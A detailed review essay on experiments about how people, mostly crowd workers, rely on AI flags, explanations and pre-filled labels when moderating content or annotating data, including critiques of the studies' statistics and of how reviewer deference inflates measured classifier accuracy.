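Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) imitated a moderator's queue of flagged posts more closely in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*. They recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, in roughly equal numbers of Asian and non-Asian Americans. Everyone judged the same 12 tweets from the Covid-19 pandemic. A classifier had labelled all 12 as anti-Asian hate, but six of those flags were wrong according to the researchers' answer key.

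One group saw only the tweet and a question asking whether they agreed with the AI's prediction. A second also saw highlighted words. The third saw a counterfactual, a minimally changed version of the tweet that the classifier would no longer label hateful, for example with "Chinese virus" changed to "corona virus". The researchers wrote these versions by hand because the software they tried produced text that was nonsensical or too different from the original.

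The group without an explanation still saw the classifier's verdict. Comparing the other groups with it can show the effect of explanations, but cannot show how much the verdict itself influenced people.

The main accuracy result is also in doubt. Nguyen and colleagues report that people shown highlights were significantly more accurate than people shown counterfactuals (47.59 percent versus 46.51), with a Cohen's d of 0.34. But given the reported standard deviations of 10.36 and 10.88 points, a gap of 1.08 points is a d of about 0.10, which would be far from significant with 190 people in the two groups. A d of 0.34 would require a gap of about 3.6 points. These figures cannot all be right. The printed test statistic matches the larger effect, so perhaps one of the averages is misprinted. Even if the difference is real, it is between two kinds of explanation, and the researchers report no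 significant gain in accuracy for either over the bare flag.

Both averages are below 50 percent, the score a person would get by confirming all 12 flags or by rejecting all 12. We can't tell from an overall score how many of the six wrong flags people caught. The low averages also cast some doubt on the answer key, because it came from two students and the researchers had picked the tweets on which the classifier was least confident. On average, a few hundred readers disagreed with the students on more than half of these borderline tweets, and it isn't clear that the readers were wrong.

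Nguyen and colleagues were at least as interested in how the work affects moderators emotionally. Participants rated six negative feelings, such as sadness and fear, before and after the task. The total rose by an average of 3.42 points with the flag alone and 1.70 with highlights. The researchers suggest that the increase may have been smaller with highlights because people could look at the few marked words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, moderators who read this way would also miss that a tweet is quoting someone else's insult.

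With counterfactuals, discomfort rose by 4.11 points among Asian participants and by 1.74 among the others. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other two screens. Asian participants were also faster with counterfactuals, taking 257 seconds for the 12 tweets, compared with 349 for the others. The researchers point out that this could give platforms a financial reason to send such posts to the people they hurt most. Participants who saw counterfactuals also became more inclined than the bare-flag group to agree with statements biased against Asians. Some of the rewritten tweets were still insulting, though the screen presented them as not hateful.

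Some of these differences may be due to chance. Five measures, three screens and two groups of participants allow about thirty simple comparisons, and one or two of those would be significant by luck alone. Several of the reported p-values are between 0.02 and 0.05.

### Newer labels and displayed scores

The closest recent counterpart to showing only a prediction is an experiment in *ComplLLM*, where participants judged whether the last reply in a conversation with a chatbot was toxic. They were right 48.2 percent of the time with a "Toxic" or "Not Toxic" label from a fine-tuned language model and 49.8 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The label didn't help even though it was the most informative of the hints provided. Short written cues about the reply raised accuracy to 60.9 percent.

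Every participant also saw a recommendation from human raters, which matches the correct answer (the majority view of all raters) in 84.7 percent of conversations across the whole dataset. If the conversations in the experiment were typical, participants could have scored about 85 percent by copying it. They scored near 50 percent, which would mean they went against a correct recommendation in at least a third of their answers. That is heavy under-reliance, though on advice from people rather than a machine. *ComplLLM* reports accuracy for each display but does not separate cases where the machine's label was right from cases where it was wrong. The label may therefore have had no effect on people's judgments, or it may have helped and misled them about equally, as in the Wikipedia experiment.

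Other recent work combines labels with text. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave people reporting illegal posts a suggested legal category and a rationale for it. The nearest evidence on displayed confidence scores comes from outside moderation, and it conflicts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) covers ten experiments in which people checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by AI. People over-relied on assistance that included a label and a confidence score, but not on search results and excerpts from the evidence shown without a verdict. Moderators can't always have that kind of help, because a search may settle whether a date is correct but not whether a joke is hateful.

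Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found that people resisted the AI instead. They showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, along with an invented AI's verdict on whether each account was truthful and a confidence level for that verdict. People departed further from more confident verdicts, especially those that accused the writer of lying. The researchers think people may want to avoid the social consequences of calling someone a liar. A hate-speech flag is also an accusation, so moderators might similarly resist one with a score of 0.99. However, the Greek teachers gave an AI's grade extra weight when it was too harsh.

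The result may not apply to real classifier scores, because Loconte and colleagues assigned the confidence levels at random. A high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one, so participants lost nothing by ignoring the number. A real score normally gives some indication of whether the flag is right. To find out whether reviewers use that information, an experimenter would have to show them the same flagged posts with and without real scores, and count overrides separately for right and wrong flags.

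People may be better at judging a classifier in general than at judging its individual flags. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), 240 crowd workers wrote keyword rules for when to trust a toxicity model instead of ruling on each comment. The model's precision was higher where their rules applied than it was without the rules.

### Error rates, old classifiers and crowd workers

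The classifiers in these experiments were wrong far more often than they would be on ordinary content. For instance, about 77 percent of the flags from Nguyen and colleagues' classifier were right before they selected its doubtful cases. The results can still be relevant to moderation, because where violations are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if it judges nearly all content correctly.

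Recent figures show that wrong flags can be common. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an average of 38 percent of the tweets scoring in the top 0.5 percent were offensive but not hate speech. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tested Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Haiku flagged 22.3 percent of them, including 65.1 percent of those that human raters considered toxic and 18.8 percent of the rest. Those rates imply that only about 22 percent of its flags matched the human labels. A queue in which half the flags are wrong is plausible even with a stricter threshold.

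Carton and colleagues expect that the error rate made their participants more sceptical than people using a typical model would be, so the ten-point rise in agreement may understate the influence of a classifier that is right nine times in ten. Harmless posts were also common in both experiments, so neither could detect people's tendency to overlook rare targets.

The age of the classifiers probably matters less, because participants saw only a verdict and some words in red, not the type of network that produced them. A newer model would make different mistakes, though. Readers can easily spot the mistake when a flag depends on a single swear word, but a model that misreads irony may be wrong about the same posts as they are. People's expectations of AI may also have changed since 2018, and nobody has rerun the Wikipedia experiment to find out.

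Using crowd workers creates a larger gap with real moderation, partly because of the task they were given. Carton and colleagues note that real moderators have training, apply a particular set of rules and usually act on a report. Their own participants were predicting a crowd's opinion with help from a model trained on crowd opinion, so they had a fairly good reason to rely on it. A moderator who knows the platform's rules can check the flag against them. Moderators also work to the platform's targets, while these participants earned extra money only for correct answers.

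The random assignment to groups still provides strong evidence that seeing the prediction moved people towards it, whether it was right or wrong, even after a warning and with money at stake for correct answers. The ten-point figure applies only to that crowd and that classifier. The evidence on highlights is weaker, because an experiment that finds no benefit among untrained people judging toxicity doesn't rule one out for reviewers who have to match a phrase to a specific rule.

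## Crowd experiments with written explanations and language-model advice

Written explanations can supply the context that highlighted words leave out. A language model might label the post about the uncle "quotes an insult to reject it" and keep a hurried reviewer from making a mistake. It might instead label the post "compares immigrants to parasites", which is harder to dismiss than a flag with no explanation because it is partly true.

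A written explanation could help a reviewer check the machine's output, or it could just make that output more convincing. Experiments need wrong explanations to distinguish these effects, because a reader who checks a correct explanation and one who accepts it unchecked give the same answer. If people check the explanations they read, correct ones should influence them a good deal and wrong ones very little. If explanations merely persuade, wrong ones should reduce accuracy about as much as correct ones improve it.

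### Thirty posts and four screens

In *BiasX*, 454 crowd workers acted as moderators for the same 30 posts. Ten were subtly toxic, ten were harmless but looked toxic, and ten were easy. The researchers chose the hard posts from those a classifier had got wrong, keeping only posts whose correct label two researchers agreed on. Workers chose among four actions: Allow, Lenient (for angry or profane posts without prejudice), Moderate (for prejudice and stereotypes) and Block (for hate speech and incitement).

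Two of the four groups saw full explanations, written either by GPT-3.5 or by two of the researchers. For a toxic post, a full explanation named the targeted group and the stereotype, as in "Implies women are physically weak". For a harmless post, it gave the reason the post only looked toxic, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate". The table gives the percentage of answers in which participants chose the correct one of the four actions.

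| What the group saw | Subtly toxic | Harmless but looks toxic | Easy | All posts | Median seconds per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 44.1 | 56.0 | 85.4 | 61.8 | 10.6 |
| Targeted group | 45.9 | 57.7 | 81.5 | 61.7 | 14.6 |
| Model's explanation | 46.5 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 61.8 | 15.0 |
| Expert's explanation | 51.3 | 63.7 | 84.4 | 66.5 | 14.9 |

Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 on harmless posts that looked toxic. The model's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts but lowered it by 2.1 on the harmless ones. Overall accuracy was therefore the same as with no explanation, although workers spent over four seconds more on each post.

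The people who wrote the expert explanations also settled the answer key, so their explanations were never wrong and more or less gave the answer away. That makes the seven-point gain less impressive, and either account would predict it. It is more surprising that so many workers disregarded the explanations. The researchers also scored the answers on an easier two-option scale, counting Allow and Lenient as "harmless" and Moderate and Block as "toxic". On that scale, workers with expert explanations judged 64.1 percent of the subtly toxic posts correctly, which means more than a third of their answers went against a correct explanation.

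*BiasX* reports two-option scores only for the two groups with full explanations, so we can't tell how much of the 7.2-point gain came from workers recognising more toxic posts and how much came from choosing the right severity for posts they would have acted on anyway.

GPT-3.5 explained only six of the ten subtly toxic posts correctly. Workers who read its explanations scored 56.4 percent on all ten by the two-option measure, 7.7 points below the expert group. If they did as well on the six correctly explained posts as the expert group did on all ten, they scored only about 45 percent on the other four. Those four may have been harder.

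One post was the joke "alabama where eharmony and ancestry are the same website", which pairs a dating site with a family-tree site to suggest that people in Alabama marry their relatives. The model's explanation missed this and described a joke about two unrelated websites. Only 39.8 percent of workers who read that explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 percent of those who saw no explanation. On another post, an insult to a transgender woman, the model's explanation was right, and accuracy rose from 39.7 to 60.2 percent. The wrong explanation lowered accuracy nearly as much as the right one raised it, which suggests that the explanations persuaded workers whether or not they were right. But the researchers picked these two posts out of thirty as illustrations, so the results can't establish this.

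Most of the model's errors were also the wrong type for studying flags, since four of its five wrong explanations called a toxic post harmless. Only one called a harmless post toxic, which is the mistake a reviewer of flagged content has to catch.

Workers did not seem to notice that the model's explanations were worse. About 77 percent of workers who read the model's explanations agreed that they had become more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78 percent in the expert group. Asking moderators whether explanations are useful is evidently a poor way to judge their quality. Showing only the name of the targeted group did not improve overall accuracy either, and 56 percent of the workers who saw it found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41 percent in each group with full explanations. They may have had to work out for themselves what the label implied.

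### Arguments for the wrong side

A better test would attach both correct and wrong explanations to the same posts. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* with 100 tweets, half of which a majority of three earlier annotators had labelled hateful. They asked GPT-3, an older language model, to explain why each tweet was hateful and why it was not. Some prompts asked for a plain reason, and others told the model to think step by step. In all, 2,400 people rated the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful), with three people rating each tweet on each screen.

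Without any explanation, the hateful tweets averaged 3.96 and the others 3.16. The explanations changed those averages as follows.

| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled hateful | Tweets labelled not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, "hateful" | −0.02 | +0.48 |
| Plain, "not hateful" | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| Step by step, "hateful" | +0.43 | +0.09 |
| Step by step, "not hateful" | −0.15 | −0.47 |
| Plain, both sides | +0.01 | −0.02 |
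| Step by step, both sides | +0.15 | −0.03 |

Changes of 0.39 or more were statistically significant and the rest were not. Plain reasons for the wrong side worked at least as well as plain reasons for the right one. A short paragraph claiming that an innocent tweet was hateful raised its rating by nearly half a point, and there is no evidence that readers checked the claim.

The step-by-step explanations produced a different pattern, which Wang and colleagues do not emphasize. Correct arguments moved the ratings by 0.43 and 0.47 points, and wrong ones by only 0.09 and 0.15, roughly as we would expect if people were testing the reasoning. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 could defend a wrong answer at length only with convoluted arguments, which readers found unsound. If so, readers would lose this protection with a model that could argue smoothly for wrong answers.

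The paper's best-known figure, that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20 percent of tweets, is weaker evidence than the ratings. Wang and colleagues counted a tweet as misclassified whenever the majority of three raters who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who saw none. Panels that small often disagree by chance. If each rater has an 80 percent chance of calling a tweet hateful, two panels of three will reach opposite verdicts about 19 percent of the time, even without explanations. The original annotators had split on half of the tweets, so chance disagreements were probably common. The researchers would have needed a second panel that also saw no explanation to measure how common they were.

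### Making an error cheap to check

The evidence so far suggests that fluent explanations persuade people to accept AI advice, but people may instead skip checking it because checking is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They suggest that earlier experiments found no such effect because reading the explanation took about as much effort as the task itself.

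They tested the idea on 731 people who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not affect over-reliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares and took effort to solve by eye, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate.

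When the researchers wrote the same route out in words ("left, up, right"), participants followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation. The words contained the same information as the drawing, but readers had to trace them square by square to find the mistake. When the route turned blue where it broke through a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Participants also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

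This is a good argument against treating over-reliance as a fixed weakness of human thinking, but it's less clear that it offers much hope for moderation. Most posts are short, so a reviewer can read the post about as quickly as the reason for the flag. The workers in *BiasX* needed under 11 seconds for a post alone and about 15 with an explanation. By the logic of Vasconcelos and colleagues, short posts are like the easy maze, where explanations don't help. A long video or a thread of 200 comments is more like the hard maze, and an explanation that points to the exact minute or comment could save the reviewer a lot of work.

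The reason also has to contain something that a reviewer can check. People can see whether a wall blocks a path in a maze, but nothing in the post about the uncle marks where the classifier's reasoning fails. Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that their account carries over to toxicity judgments, which often lack a single correct answer. Still, reviewers can test some reasons. They can check "The writer endorses the comparison" against the next sentence, "I left the table". "This post dehumanises immigrants" gives them nothing to look for beyond the insult.

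An experiment on factual questions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) fits this distinction. Explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether they were right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. People can see a contradiction, like a route through a wall, without redoing the task. In moderation, the equivalent of a source might be the exact policy clause, which a reviewer can compare with the post.

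### Arguments on both sides

Another remedy is to have the model argue both sides. When Wang and colleagues showed the arguments for and against side by side, ratings returned almost exactly to where they had been with no explanation. The two arguments may have cancelled each other out. That would protect reviewers from a one-sided explanation, but it wouldn't make them better at the job than they were without help.

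Length is also a problem. The step-by-step version of both arguments averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it rated the tweet without scrolling to the end. When the researchers dropped these ratings, the verdicts were closer to those of the no-explanation panel, though this also left a more careful group of readers. Moderators at Snapchat spend 18 seconds on a post, which is too little time to read an explanation of that length.

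Sekwenz and colleagues found a much larger benefit in their experiment on reporting illegal posts under German law. Each of the 450 participants went through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to pick the legal provision that each illegal post broke. One group saw a single highlighted provision with a short rationale. A second saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected, and a third had no help. In both groups with AI help, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

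| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The 28-point difference on wrong advice is one of the largest effects in this literature. It is more striking because three-quarters of the participants chose correctly even though the researchers had given the wrong provision a stronger case than its rivals. The benefit was greatest when the wrong provision was legally close to the right one, and smaller when it was irrelevant, a mistake that people tended to catch on either screen. The 4.7-point difference on correct advice could be due to chance. When the advice was right, participants with both sets of arguments took a median of 236 seconds, compared with 204 for those with one suggestion.

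However, only one of the two screens highlighted an answer, so some of the 28 points may have come from removing the highlight rather than from changing the arguments. The researchers also compared the two forms of advice only with each other in these tests, so the results don't show whether the single suggestion was worse than no advice.

The participants were also members of the public reporting posts, not moderators. They chose a legal category for a post that really was illegal, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported a harmless one. The wrong advice could put a report under the wrong legal heading, but it never labeled a harmless post illegal. Better categories did not lead to milder decisions. When the AI suggested too broad a provision, 91.7 percent of people shown both sets of arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5 percent of those shown one suggestion,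 a difference that could be due to chance.

### Advice that looks like confirmation

People sometimes treat a written reason as proof that somebody has already done the checking. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Power Echoes*, a study of disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Fifty people judged 70 disputes each, rating on a five-point scale which side they supported. In many of the disputes, the researchers had added a phrase to one side's statement, such as an appeal to platform rules or a threat to complain. Half of the participants also saw advice that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had written it using the votes and comments of the site's users.

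The design gets round the lack of a correct answer quite neatly. If the added phrase contains no evidence, any change in support is a bias, whoever deserved to win. (Some phrases did contain evidence, though. A merchant who offers free snacks to customers left outside has given people a reason to think better of the shop.)

Without advice, five types of phrase moved people towards the merchant, the stronger party. With advice, threats, offers of compensation, technical language and longer statements had weaker effects, and the effect of technical language was no longer significant. The effect of platform rules grew stronger, and a new effect appeared for links to outside authorities, even though the links led nowhere. Li and colleagues conclude that AI advice reduces most biases but worsens one and introduces another.

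That conclusion is stronger than their data support. When they compared the two groups directly, only the effect of threats differed significantly (p = 0.014), out of eleven comparisons. The supposedly new bias hardly changed in size. Based on the reported effect sizes and standard deviations, links moved people towards the merchant by about 0.26 points without advice and 0.30 points with it. The second figure reached significance because the answers in that group varied less.

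The interviews are more convincing than the statistics here. One participant said of the citations, "given the verification by AI, I perceive them as more trustworthy", although there was no AI and nobody had verified them.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar habit among 240 people judging used-car prices. The AI's advice combined two assessments, one of the car's photographs and one of its specifications. Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, although it was right 75 percent of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. Seeing the assessments disagree had no effect on how often participants followed the advice. Agreement between a flag and its written explanation is even less informative, since the same model may well have produced both.

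In Mishra and colleagues' study, explanations also made participants follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Accuracy still rose because three-quarters of the advice was correct.

### Rarer errors and better arguments

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are long out of date. In *BiasX*, GPT-4 already judged 80 percent of the subtly toxic posts correctly, compared with 60 percent for GPT-3.5, and current models would presumably do better. Their explanations should also be closer to the experts' explanations, which would help reviewers on most posts. But a strong model is most likely to be wrong where the wrong reading is plausible, and it can defend that reading well. None of these moderation experiments tested such errors. Wang and colleagues assigned GPT-3 the wrong side to argue, Sekwenz and colleagues planted errors deliberately, and the errors in *BiasX* came from a weaker model that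 could miss a joke about Alabama.

The closest recent evidence is *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which used 122 general questions on which a model had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77 percent of the time when the model was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. The study did not find this pattern when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. The short written cues in *ComplLLM* also worked better than a bare verdict.

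Which screen gives higher overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates from the reporting experiment are accurate and stay the same as errors become rarer, showing arguments for and against gives higher overall accuracy when the advice is right less than about 86 percent of the time, and showing a single suggestion gives higher accuracy above that. When the advice is right 95 percent of the time, the single suggestion leads to 84.7 percent correct decisions, compared with 81.6 percent for the arguments, and it is faster. But people who see the single suggestion miss 54 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 26 percent for people who see both sets of arguments. At that accuracy, a platform that compares the two screens by speed and overall accuracy will choose the one that lets through about twice as many of the AI's errors.

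## Experiments with pre-filled labels

A pre-filled label goes further than advice because it stands unless the reviewer changes it. The best evidence on how people treat such labels comes from people who label texts or tables to train and test software. Their work resembles moderation in its pace and its short, repetitive judgments, but their mistakes usually don't affect any user. They may check less carefully than a moderator who knows that a mistake removes somebody's post, or more carefully than one with a daily target.

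### One click or several

Suppose the system has filed the post about the uncle under "hate speech: dehumanising comparison" and entered "remove". The reviewer can accept this with one click. To correct it, she has to notice the mistake, search the list of policies, choose another entry and perhaps type a justification. According to training material from Stream, which sells moderation software, the system may already have blocked a post or hidden it from everyone except its author before a moderator sees it. The moderator can then approve the action, override it or escalate the case.

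How much extra work a correction takes depends on the mistake. If "no violation" sits next to "confirm", a reviewer can reject a wrong flag as quickly as confirm it, with one click, but a violation filed under the wrong policy still requires a search for the right one. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) describes a screen that shows the five most likely labels and lets the user open the rest if necessary. This saves time if the right label is among the five, but otherwise adds a step. Even when both options take one click, correcting a label takes more effort because a reviewer has to read the post to do it sensibly, but can accept a label without reading.

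### Early studies

Linguists building the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled English, found in the early 1990s that labelling by hand took twice as long as correcting a program's output and produced about 50 percent more errors. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) looked for biases that pre-filled labels might introduce. Two annotators marked the part of speech of every word in 50 sentences by hand, and later did the same sentences again with labels already filled in. Half the sentences had labels from a program with 96.4 percent accuracy, and the other half had labels from one with 81.6 percent accuracy.

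The less accurate annotator improved with both programs, from 94.1 to 97.1 percent with the better one. The more accurate annotator did about as well as before with the better program but fell from 98.1 to 95.8 percent with the weaker one. That drop proves little, because it amounts to about a dozen words and the two participants had seen the sentences before. With the better program's labels, the more accurate annotator made fewer random errors and more systematic ones, such as calling past participles adjectives, which the program also tended to do. If moderators' errors changed in the same way, moderators would repeatedly misjudge the same kinds of post, such as those that quote an insult to condemn it.

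Both annotators needed about 2.5 minutes for ten sentences with the better program, instead of 7.5 and 11.5. Only a program with 66.5 percent accuracy slowed them down significantly. Fort and Sagot suggest that the total time consists of reading time, which barely depends on the quality of the labels, and correction time, which grows with the number of errors. If so, once a classifier is fairly good, a reviewer can work much faster only by reading less.

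Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) ran experiments in which people checked the coding of survey answers with the original codes in view. The checkers missed at least half of the errors (*Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*). Checkers who can't see the original codes find more errors, but that procedure costs more.

### Ten emissions tables

Beck and colleagues based their experiment on that survey research. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Above each table was a sentence giving one emissions figure "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves. They randomly varied three things: whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, whether anyone who rejected a suggestion had to enter the correct figure, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants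 would earn a £0.75 bonus. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

People accepted about 18 percent of the suggestions that contained a misspelt number and 23 percent of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They accepted 69 percent of the suggestions that broke a rule about which figures count, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. If misspelt numbers, wrong years, wrong categories and rule errors were equally common, people accepted about a third of the wrong suggestions overall. A wrong flag on the post about the uncle is most like a rule error, because the post does contain an insult and the classifier's mistake is in how it applies the policy.

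Some of those errors may not be due to deference. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many people would have chosen the same wrong figures unaided. Participants also rejected one correct suggestion 79 percent of the time, because judging it took specialist knowledge of how companies account for their electricity. Difficult rules evidently led people to reject correct suggestions as well as accept wrong ones.

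When participants had to enter a correct figure for each suggestion they rejected, they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68 versus 66 percent), but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work therefore changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. With the same shift in a moderation queue, moderators would uphold more wrong flags and release fewer violations. Beck and colleagues recommend that one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting a suggestion creates no extra work for the person who does it.

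The other two changes had no clear effect. People did not become noticeably more suspicious after three wrong suggestions at the start, or complacent after three right ones. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had seen ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began, so three may be too few to form a habit. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best.

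Participants' attitudes to AI were more closely linked to their performance than their age, sex or ethnicity were. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six survey questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. This is a correlation, and a habit of reading carefully might make people both more sceptical and more accurate. Most participants had not taken the survey, and they performed much like those who favoured AI.

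### Labels with no single right answer

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested suggested labels on a subjective task, in which sensible people can disagree about what a remark expresses. The main experiment used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Crowd workers chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", and could apply several to a quote. One group saw no suggestions. A second saw a list of labels suggested by GPT-4, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth found the suggested labels already highlighted on the answer form. Five people labelled each quote in each condition.

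Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose only 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, majorities chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on the display. All five people agreed on 8 percent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and on 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted. The note about AI made little difference to how many suggestions people accepted. This fits anchoring better than a special trust in machines, though some people in the other groups may have guessed the source.

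This looks far larger than the ten-point rise in agreement in the Wikipedia experiment by Carton and colleagues, but part of the difference comes from counting majority votes. If each person's chance of choosing a suggested label rises from 45 to 70 percent, the chance that at least three of five choose it rises from 41 to 84 percent. Voting normally cancels individual quirks, but here it magnified an influence that all five people shared. The same problem would arise on a platform that sends a disputed post to several reviewers who all see the same pre-filled decision.

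The suggestions did not save time. People took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 78 or 79 with the list, and 66 with highlighted labels. Part of the increase may be because people who saw suggestions also had to rate them. But in a small check in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelling emotions in short texts took about 50 percent longer after the researchers removed the model's labels, and their agreement fell only slightly.

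People who saw suggestions in the New York experiment also reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. They did no better or worse on test questions mixed into the work, so they were probably not clicking through without reading. But nearly everyone agreed on the answers to those questions, so they would not show whether people deferred to the suggestions on the doubtful quotes.

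Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, so the shift towards GPT-4's labels does not necessarily mean that workers made more errors. When workers saw the list of suggestions, the number of quotes labelled as coming from people who based their vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions may have drawn attention to a theme that people had overlooked, or led workers to apply the label too loosely.

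### How pre-filled answers inflate accuracy

Companies and researchers often use human-reviewed labels to measure how good a classifier is. If the reviewers saw the classifier's labels first, they leave some of its errors uncorrected, and the evaluation counts those errors as correct.

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 posts as violations or harmless and gets 800 right. Reviewers see its labels already filled in, correct 100 of the 200 wrong ones and change nothing else. Measured against the reviewed labels, the classifier appears to be right 900 times. The company then tests a rival that is right on 85 percent of posts, including 85 percent of those the first classifier got wrong. The rival matches the reviewed labels on only 780 posts, which include 765 of the 900 where the reviewed label is right and 15 of the 100 where it is wrong.

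| | True accuracy | Accuracy against the reviewed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that filled in the labels | 80% | 90% |
| Rival | 85% | 78% |

The company would keep the worse classifier. In general, if a classifier's true accuracy is a and reviewers accept a share u of its wrong labels without changing any right ones, its measured accuracy is a + (1 − a)u, which reaches 100% when reviewers accept every label.

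Schroeder and colleagues measured this inflation using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of true cases that a model finds. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The corresponding scores for Llama, another language model, were 0.44 and 0.79.

Even the change of ranking has occurred in practice. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) made three answer keys for the same 360 sentences. For the first, one trained student labelled the grammar from scratch and another reviewed the result. For each of the other two, students corrected the output of a different parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence relate to each other. Nobody told the reviewers whether a person or a program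 had produced the labels in front of them. The table gives the percentage of words each parser analysed correctly according to each key.

| Answer key | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Student's labels, reviewed | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers were equally accurate when scored against the first key, but each scored higher than the other against the key that started from its own output. This bias appeared even though the students had months of experience and had to delete a mark beside each word to approve its labels, a step meant to stop them from accepting labels passively.

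Other students then compared the disputed labels without knowing where they came from. They preferred the version that a person had started in roughly 57 to 64 percent of cases. This rose to between 74 and 85 percent when a reviewer had approved an answer that only one parser gave. When both parsers had given the same answer, the students were nearly evenly split, so some of the labels that people accepted were reasonable alternatives.

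A platform would make the same mistake if it estimated precision from the share of flags that reviewers confirm. If 80 percent of flags were correct, and reviewers confirmed all of those and half of the wrong ones, the estimate would be 90 percent. If the platform then automated removals because that figure looked high enough, it would be dropping human review partly because the reviewers' deference had inflated the estimate.

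### Hate speech and toxicity

No one seems to have run an experiment that gives some reviewers a pre-filled decision on hate speech, toxicity or another policy violation, gives others none, and counts how many known errors each group accepts. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of image and text pairs, is among the closest work. Annotators saw a model's labels and explanations for the text and the image separately, then decided whether the combination was hateful. Agreement between annotators was 0.59 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), and 0.94 after the researchers removed items without a consensus. Neither figure measures how often annotators followed the model when it was wrong, and the model had not filled in the final decision.

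Other researchers have tried to avoid the problem without measuring it. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026), a person and a language model separately judged whether claims in posts from a white supremacist forum deserved fact-checking. A second person settled disagreements without knowing which label was the model's.

The study that looks most like a moderation queue examined toxic comments on GitHub, a site where programmers collaborate. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) had a small language model label 124,757 conversations, and a second program picked out 1,874 whose labels looked doubtful. Two of the researchers reviewed these while seeing the model's label and explanation, spending about half a minute on each. They changed 169 labels, or 9 percent. In earlier tests on conversations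 that people had already labelled, about 68 percent of the labels the second program picked out were wrong.

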